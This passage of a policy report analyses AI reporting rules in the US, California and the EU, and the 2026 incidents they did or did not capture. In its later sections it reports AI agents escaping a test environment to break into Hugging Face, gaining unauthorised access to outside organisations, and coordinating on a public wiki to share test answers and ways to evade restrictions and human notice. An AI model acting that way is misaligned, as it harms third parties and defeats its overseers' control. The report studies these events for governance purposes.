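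BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all existing models had used less compute than the training threshold. Most of the first notices would therefore have concerned plans. Lawyers writing for Inside Government Contracts pointed out that a company's intention was enough to trigger the duty to report.

Once a company had reported to BIS, it would have had to send an email in any later quarter with no covered activity to confirm that it had none. It could have stopped only after seven such emails in a row. BIS would therefore have noticed if one of these companies stopped reporting, but it would have had no similar check on companies that had never reported.

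The proposed text set no fines of its own, but according to Bullock, companies that failed to comply could have faced civil and criminal penalties. The Defense Production Act generally prohibits publishing the companies' answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defence.

BIS could also ask about subjects not listed in the rule. OpenAI objected to this in its public comment and wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for twice-yearly instead of quarterly reports, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the data. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected more broadly that the Defense Production Act was for emergencies. None of the leading AI companies that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle.

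### What companies had already promised

The companies had already made similar promises. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), 15 leading AI companies gave Biden voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks with governments and one another.

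These commitments covered many of the same topics as section 4.2, but each company could decide what to share and when. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have chosen the questions and set the deadlines, and it would have been illegal for a company to withhold an embarrassing test result. The rule would also have applied to companies that had made no commitments.

Bullock thinks the companies accepted the idea of mandatory reports because of their earlier promises. But the proposed rule required only information, so a company that reported a 10^26 run would not have had to delay it or add safeguards. The companies' comments are therefore weak evidence of how they would react if a report could stop a project or lead to a fine.

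### Revocation

Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as he had promised during the campaign. The comment period on the proposed rule had closed three months earlier, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version. Bullock had expected BIS to adopt an amended rule soon, unless the next administration changed course.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one. If BIS had finished its rule, the new administration would normally have had to publish a proposal to repeal it and invite comments, although officials could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime. Repealing a statute would have required Congress to pass another one. California wrote the order's 10^26 threshold into a statute, SB 53, so a new governor cannot remove the threshold alone.

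Biden did gain speed by using an order. BIS sent out its survey 88 days after he signed it, while Mehra notes that Congress had introduced more than 120 AI bills and passed only a handful. The revocation also left the Defense Production Act untouched, so a later president could order another survey under section 705 if Congress keeps that power in force. But companies have little reason to build a permanent reporting system around a duty that may disappear at the next election, and an agency that collects information for only a year or so has little time to learn how to use it.

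### What the federal government receives in late 2026

No federal rule now requires developers to report large training runs. The government relies on voluntary arrangements, some of which give it much closer access to models than the 2024 survey did.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to August 2024 and says CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards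 or none, so that it can see what the underlying model can do. Government testers can learn far more this way than from a compute estimate, but they depend on the developer to provide the model.

In June 2026 Trump added a second arrangement with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its trigger is capability instead of compute. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide how good at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order explicitly rules out using these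 provisions to create a mandatory licence.

The administration finalised the framework's details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still secret in October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models they covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Even if companies feel obliged to take part, outsiders cannot tell which models should have been submitted, and so cannot notice when one is missing. The timetable is also based on a model's release, so it does not suit models kept in-house.

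The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee this work.

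The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to the following timetable, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

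The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will report to the company's own board committee, and the accord does not entitle the government to see what they report. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that misses a deadline risks bad publicity and the administration's displeasure.

The accord leaves open the possibility that these measures will later become law. Congress had not replaced the reporting duties in section 4.2 by early December 2026. A bipartisan discussion draft released in June would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress overrode the state reporting laws without creating a federal reporting duty, American developers would have fewer legal obligations to report than they have now.

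## What does California's SB 53 make developers publish and report?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model they release. They must also send the state confidential reports on internal use and serious accidents. The law does not require developers to tell the state when they begin a training run.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. After that dispute, several states turned from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, following recommendations from experts whom Newsom had convened (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to the findings at the start of the Act, the legislature made disclosure compulsory because the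 major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

### Which developers and risks the law covers

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The Act counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by doing its arithmetic in whole numbers. It also counts operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs). A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and 3 × 10^25 in these later stages would have a frontier model.

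A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, long before the run passes the threshold.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that raised $5 billion in 2025 but sold only $100 million of services would not have been a large frontier developer in 2026, even if it had trained one of the world's biggest models.

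The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
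- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The words "single incident" narrow the definition considerably. A model that helped criminals commit 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each would cause $2 billion of losses, but arguably no single incident would come near the threshold.

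### What developers must publish

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES |
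| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES |
| Disclosure of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous models, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. It must also explain how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

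Developers decide what their frameworks promise. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. But large developers must comply with what they write. A company that promises to have outsiders test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons breaks the law if it skips the tests. A promise only to consider outside testing would bind it much less. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

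In its transparency report, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold needs to give only its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as highly capable in biology but not in improving AI itself.

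The report does not have to state the model's training compute, so readers cannot use it to check whether a company has correctly placed itself above or below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so investigators can still ask for it.

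### What Cal OES receives

A model used only inside the company does not need a transparency report, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. However, large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's law therefore covers in-house models explicitly, while EU lawyers still disagree about whether the wording of the AI Act covers them.

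The Act does not list what a summary must contain, and a developer can propose reporting less often than every three months if the schedule is reasonable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check its account. The paper still considers the incentive to mislead weak, because regulators can return to the written reports if the claims later prove wrong. That argument depends on somebody eventually learning the truth, which is less likely for a model that never leaves the company.

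An incident report must give the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
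- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Only the rule on deception applies before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not normally have to report the theft, even though a warning would be most useful then. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold either.

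Cal OES must restrict the summaries on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The public cannot obtain the summaries or incident reports through a public-records request. The Attorney General and Cal OES can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

### The ban on misleading statements

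The Act prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

As worded, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk whether or not the Act requires them, including those in a launch post, an interview with the chief executive or a confidential summary for Cal OES. A developer may choose whether to announce a new ability, but if it comments on the associated catastrophic risk, the state can take action if the comment is false.

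Suppose a company's tests showed that a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, but the company rated it below that level in its transparency report. The state could compare the published result with the company's records, much as a securities regulator compares a company's accounts with its books. It would not need its own laboratory or its own view of how dangerous the model was.

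Such a comparison works best on specific claims. If a developer wrote only that it took biological risk seriously, the Attorney General would struggle to prove the statement false. If the developer had run no tests, there would be no test record to contradict it. The ban also does not generally cover omissions, unless they make the rest of a statement misleading.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the most likely to notice a false report. The Act forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share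 the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses.

An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A software engineer who happened to see a falsified test result would probably not qualify.

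That engineer would still be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report violations of law. SB 53 makes that law more useful because a large developer that breaks its own framework now commits a violation that any employee can report. The gap in protection is widest for practices that are dangerous but lawful, since an engineer outside the safety team who reported one could not rely on SB 53's special protection.

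### Fines, and what the law leaves out

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. They apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they also have reporting duties.

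The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the computing for a 10^26-operation run costs $70 million. EU fines can be far higher for a large company because they rise with turnover. SB 53 does not specify how to count multiple violations. If each missed quarterly summary were a separate violation, a company that sent none for a year would risk up to $4 million in fines. For a company that can afford to train a frontier model, bad publicity and an investigation could matter more than the fine.

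SB 53 requires no notice when training starts and no approval before training or release. Suppose a large developer starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 March, finishes on 1 June and launches the model on 1 October. Under the EU's rule, the developer would have to give notice within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass 10^25 operations, probably before training began. In California, it would have to publish its transparency report by 1 October. Cal OES might learn of the model earlier from a summary on internal use, but only if the developer had assessed that use by then and chose to identify the model.

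SB 53 also gives Cal OES no power to inspect models and does not require an independent audit. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement also recommended mandatory safety standards and wider incident reporting.

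### The first year

Cal OES set up a secure online portal under its Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers use the portal to submit incident reports and summaries on internal use, and members of the public can also report incidents. The number of submissions is not publicly known. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers.

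*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie study with Scott Singer as lead writer, still treats several basic choices as open: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. The study supports the law's approach but concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. At least one contributor to the study has since joined Cal OES.

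The published frameworks are easier to study than the confidential reports. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every available public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. For 64% of material changes, the developer's own account of the revision did not tell readers both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention the commitment at all. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more likely to omit these from their accounts than changes that strengthened one.

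These figures do not measure violations of SB 53, and many of the revisions predate the law. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no independent human coder checked Zhu's judgements. But the figures show a weakness in the duty to justify a material modification within 30 days. A developer can give an honest reason for revising its framework without listing every promise it has dropped. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to the framework it wrote for compliance, covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.

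In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public allegation of non-compliance with SB 53, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The group alleged that the release broke the law because OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI should therefore have put safeguards in place against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities (Fortune, 2026).

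OpenAI denied that the framework required those safeguards in this case and told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. A spokesperson for the Attorney General told Fortune (2026) that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not announce a finding. The dispute is awkward for the state because OpenAI wrote the rule it is accused of breaking, and a court would have to decide how far to accept the company's own reading of it.

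A second allegation, in September, was easier for outsiders to check. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

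OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the newer models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements. This answer is weak on loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk. OpenAI may have broken its own framework if it did not assign the tiers, and its transparency reports may have been incomplete if it assigned them but published no summary of the results.

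No court or regulator is known to have ruled on either allegation. The state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, but the heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not SB 53. The Midas Project built its case from documents that OpenAI had published, so SB 53 has at least let outsiders compare a developer's promises with its conduct. They cannot do the same with the summaries sent to Cal OES.

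### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, adopted in 2026, follow California's model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules. New York, like California, requires confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois goes further by requiring independent third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). These audits address the main weakness of California's system, that a company largely reports on itself.

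Apart from free-speech challenges, the main legal threat to these laws is federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. But an executive order generally cannot override a state statute without an act of Congress, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Congress had passed no such act by early December 2026, and the discussion draft released in June would temporarily override only certain state AI laws. The three laws still stand for now, but a single federal statute could override them all.

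California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a milder outcome, in which Congress creates federal duties without expressly overriding state law. Courts can still find that a federal law overrides a state law by implication, for example if a company cannot obey both. Each state's law therefore lets a state agency accept a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then choose to follow that standard, but breaking it also breaks state law. In California and New York this option covers only incident reports, while Illinois extends it to frameworks and audits. Morrison Foerster expects these clauses to make implied pre-emption less likely. They would not help against a statute that expressly overrode state law.

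Even without action by Congress, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing contract required a developer to keep certain results secret, the developer could argue that it no longer had to include them in its reports to California.

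## What did the rules bring to light in 2026?

In 2026 officials received some confidential information under the EU's reporting rules about AI models that had broken into other organisations' computers. The public learned of each known case from a company or from outside researchers, and California's incident rule appears to have covered none of these cases.

These break-ins are a harder test of compelled disclosure than model launches, because a break-in exposes the developer to regulators and lawsuits, while a launch attracts customers. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out a task without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems, used a German-language website as their own message board and, according to outside researchers, targeted a software registry called RubyGems. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside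 organisations.

### The EU duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model in the systemic-risk class to report any serious incident the model causes to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to explain what it has done about the problem. The developer must judge for itself whether an incident is serious, whereas it can calculate whether it has to notify the Commission of a new model.

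The Act defines a serious incident by its results. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

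Breaking into a computer is not on the list, so a break-in would count only if it had certain consequences, for example if the model copied personal data in breach of EU data-protection law. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

The Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories promise to track, document, report and correct serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these promises apply throughout a model's life, including before deployment. The deadlines include five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. The Commission published a template for the reports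 in November 2025. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Neither the Act nor the Code clearly covers unintended model behaviour that causes no measurable harm. The Next Web could find no obvious deadline for reporting it. Models often do unexpected things in testing, so a very low reporting threshold would produce too many reports for the AI Office's few safety staff. With a high threshold, the office may never hear of near misses that could help it prevent a serious incident.

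### The known cases

| Case | Who revealed it, and when | Formal report to the AI Office | Reportable under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face described the intrusion in mid-July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | Yes, on a date not made public | No, according to the state |
| OpenAI and the German-language website | Outside researchers on 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it the next day | Accounts conflict | No |
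| OpenAI and RubyGems | Outside researchers on 11 September | No, as of 18 September | Probably not |
| Anthropic and three outside organisations | Anthropic, in late July | None publicly confirmed, but Anthropic told the Commission privately | No |

The cases became public out of order. The website and RubyGems incidents happened in the spring, before the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody outside OpenAI wrote about them until September.

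### Who told whom about Hugging Face

The Commission's account of this break-in differs from that of Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The events seem to have run as follows:

1. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and spent four or five days, depending on the account, attacking Hugging Face.
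2. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In a blog post it said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, as the German broadcaster DW reported. It also alerted the authorities before it knew whose models they were, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.
3. OpenAI privately told the European Commission that its models were involved.
4. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, the date given in Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). This was about a week after the post by Hugging Face.
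5. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public".

The official's remark in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* is the only evidence that the third step came before the fourth. The official did not say how much warning OpenAI had given the Commission. But OpenAI did notify the AI Office at some point. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) states that the company disclosed the incident both publicly and to the regulator, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms this.

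Benifei and the official may both have been describing what they saw. OpenAI's message went to the Commission, which enforces the Act, and a member of Parliament would have had no right to see it. Benifei was also correct that the EU had to wait for OpenAI. Hugging Face could report that an AI system had attacked it, but did not know which developer the system came from. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, suspected a leading developer.

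OpenAI gave its private notice before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking this duty. The early notice is only weak evidence that the duty works without a penalty. The victim had already published its account and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI had reason to expect exposure. A company that expects the truth to come out within days loses little by telling the regulator first.

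Even after the disclosure, outsiders depended on OpenAI for the details. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that on 25 July Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the hack so that others could study it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* noted that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it.

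### The website and RubyGems

DSEwiki is a programmers' website in German whose pages are open to editing by any visitor. OpenAI's agents posted roughly 18,000 messages there in May and June. They swapped answers to test questions and advice on getting round their restrictions and avoiding human notice, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026). The Nightingale Collective, a research group, published its findings on 4 September.

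Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that a spokesperson denied the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. It had handled Hugging Face as a security incident, for which companies have well-established procedures.

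It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal report on the website incident. When reporters asked on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied, "We have indeed received an incident report" (AFP, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). Reuters took this to mean a report on the website in *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, as did Benton and The Next Web. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the website incident.

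Several outlets support the first version, but they all rely on Regnier's remarks, so they count as one source. In context, Regnier seems to have meant the website. But Regnier might have meant the report on Hugging Face, or Euractiv might have meant that OpenAI failed to report the website before others exposed it. The Commission could settle this by giving a date, but Regnier declined to give one.

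The date also affects whether OpenAI complied. If its leaders learned of the incident on 15 August and the Code's 15-day deadline applied, the report would have been due by 30 August, five days before the researchers published. A report sent on 5 or 6 September would have been late and would have given the AI Office little information beyond what was already in the news. If the incident was not serious as the Act defines it, no deadline applied and any report was voluntary.

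Outside researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it had reported the gravest known case but not this one.

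The missing report does not prove a breach. If OpenAI's version is right, there was nothing serious to report, and even if the researchers are right, the failed attempt may have caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. But the AI Office can hardly judge between the two versions without OpenAI's records, and a company that has classed an event as harmless has no duty to send them without being asked.

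### Did EU law require reports?

Lawyers disagree even about the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI did report. The dispute stems from the question of how far the Act covers unreleased models.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The model chiefly responsible was an unreleased OpenAI research model. If Küsters is right, OpenAI's report was voluntary, even though the company submitted it through the official channel.

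The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was involved. OpenAI sells that model in Europe, so the company had to report serious incidents involving it. This argument would not apply to an incident involving only unreleased models.

A broader argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's models ended up operating on Hugging Face, although OpenAI did not set out to test them there. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act could not be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out into the real world. However, "testing" normally means something a developer does deliberately, so the term may not cover an accidental escape.

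The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He also argued that the risk arises once the technology exists, even if no one has launched it, and that the Act would need changing if the exemption turned out to be broad.

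Even if the Act covers the models, only a serious incident has to be reported. IAPP reported that the intruders at Hugging Face reached some internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. That fits the Code's category of a cybersecurity breach better than the Act's list of harms. The website is a weaker case, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage. Herbosch concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

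Because of this uncertainty, a company that wants good relations with the Commission can report a doubtful case, while one that fears the consequences has a respectable legal argument for not reporting it. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on the point, and the Commission had not announced a fine over any of these incidents.

### Why California's rule did not apply

The Hugging Face case fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German website cases either. The law would probably exclude the RubyGems case too, because nobody is known to have suffered physical harm in it.

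The legislature chose this threshold. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 arguably did apply. Its category for models that deceive their developer does not require an injury, and agents that advised one another on how to avoid human notice come close to fitting it. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely acted where OpenAI was not looking. It would also have to show that a catastrophe had become materially more likely, and a website full of answers to test questions is weak evidence of that.

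Senator Wiener blamed Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which would have required outside auditors. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### OpenAI's proposals

On 21 August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major developer to call for changes to it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. These would be acts that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information". OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protection throughout a model's development.

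The word "could" would lower the threshold considerably, because a developer would no longer have to wait for injury or even for a successful theft. The requirement of confidential information would narrow it again. Applied to the known cases, the proposal gives uneven results:

- Hugging Face would qualify, since the models got past its security and reached internal data.
- Anthropic's cases would probably qualify, depending on what its model could see inside the three organisations.
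- RubyGems would depend on whose account is right. If the agents only collected public information, OpenAI would have had nothing to report.
- The German website would probably not qualify, because its pages were public and anyone could edit them.

OpenAI's wording would therefore clearly cover the break-in it had already announced, but might leave out both incidents that outsiders exposed two or three weeks later. This does not make the proposal insincere, since a duty to monitor models in training would be new in California and would also apply to competitors that might be less willing to disclose incidents. But the wording shows the risk of letting a company define an incident when only that company knows of all the incidents.

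In September, after confirming the website incident, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and that it was working on one with dozens of government agencies. On 16 September it published an internal framework meant to speed up such reports, along with previously undisclosed cases of misalignment, Euractiv reported.

The framework could bring out incidents that neither Article 55 nor SB 53 clearly covers, but it is voluntary. OpenAI decides which events qualify and can change the framework, unless the company includes it in the published safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. Publishing the extra cases was still a real disclosure because, as far as is known, no outsider was about to reveal them. OpenAI published them 12 days after the Nightingale Collective's findings, when it was already under pressure to show that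 it was not hiding more.

### The first information requests

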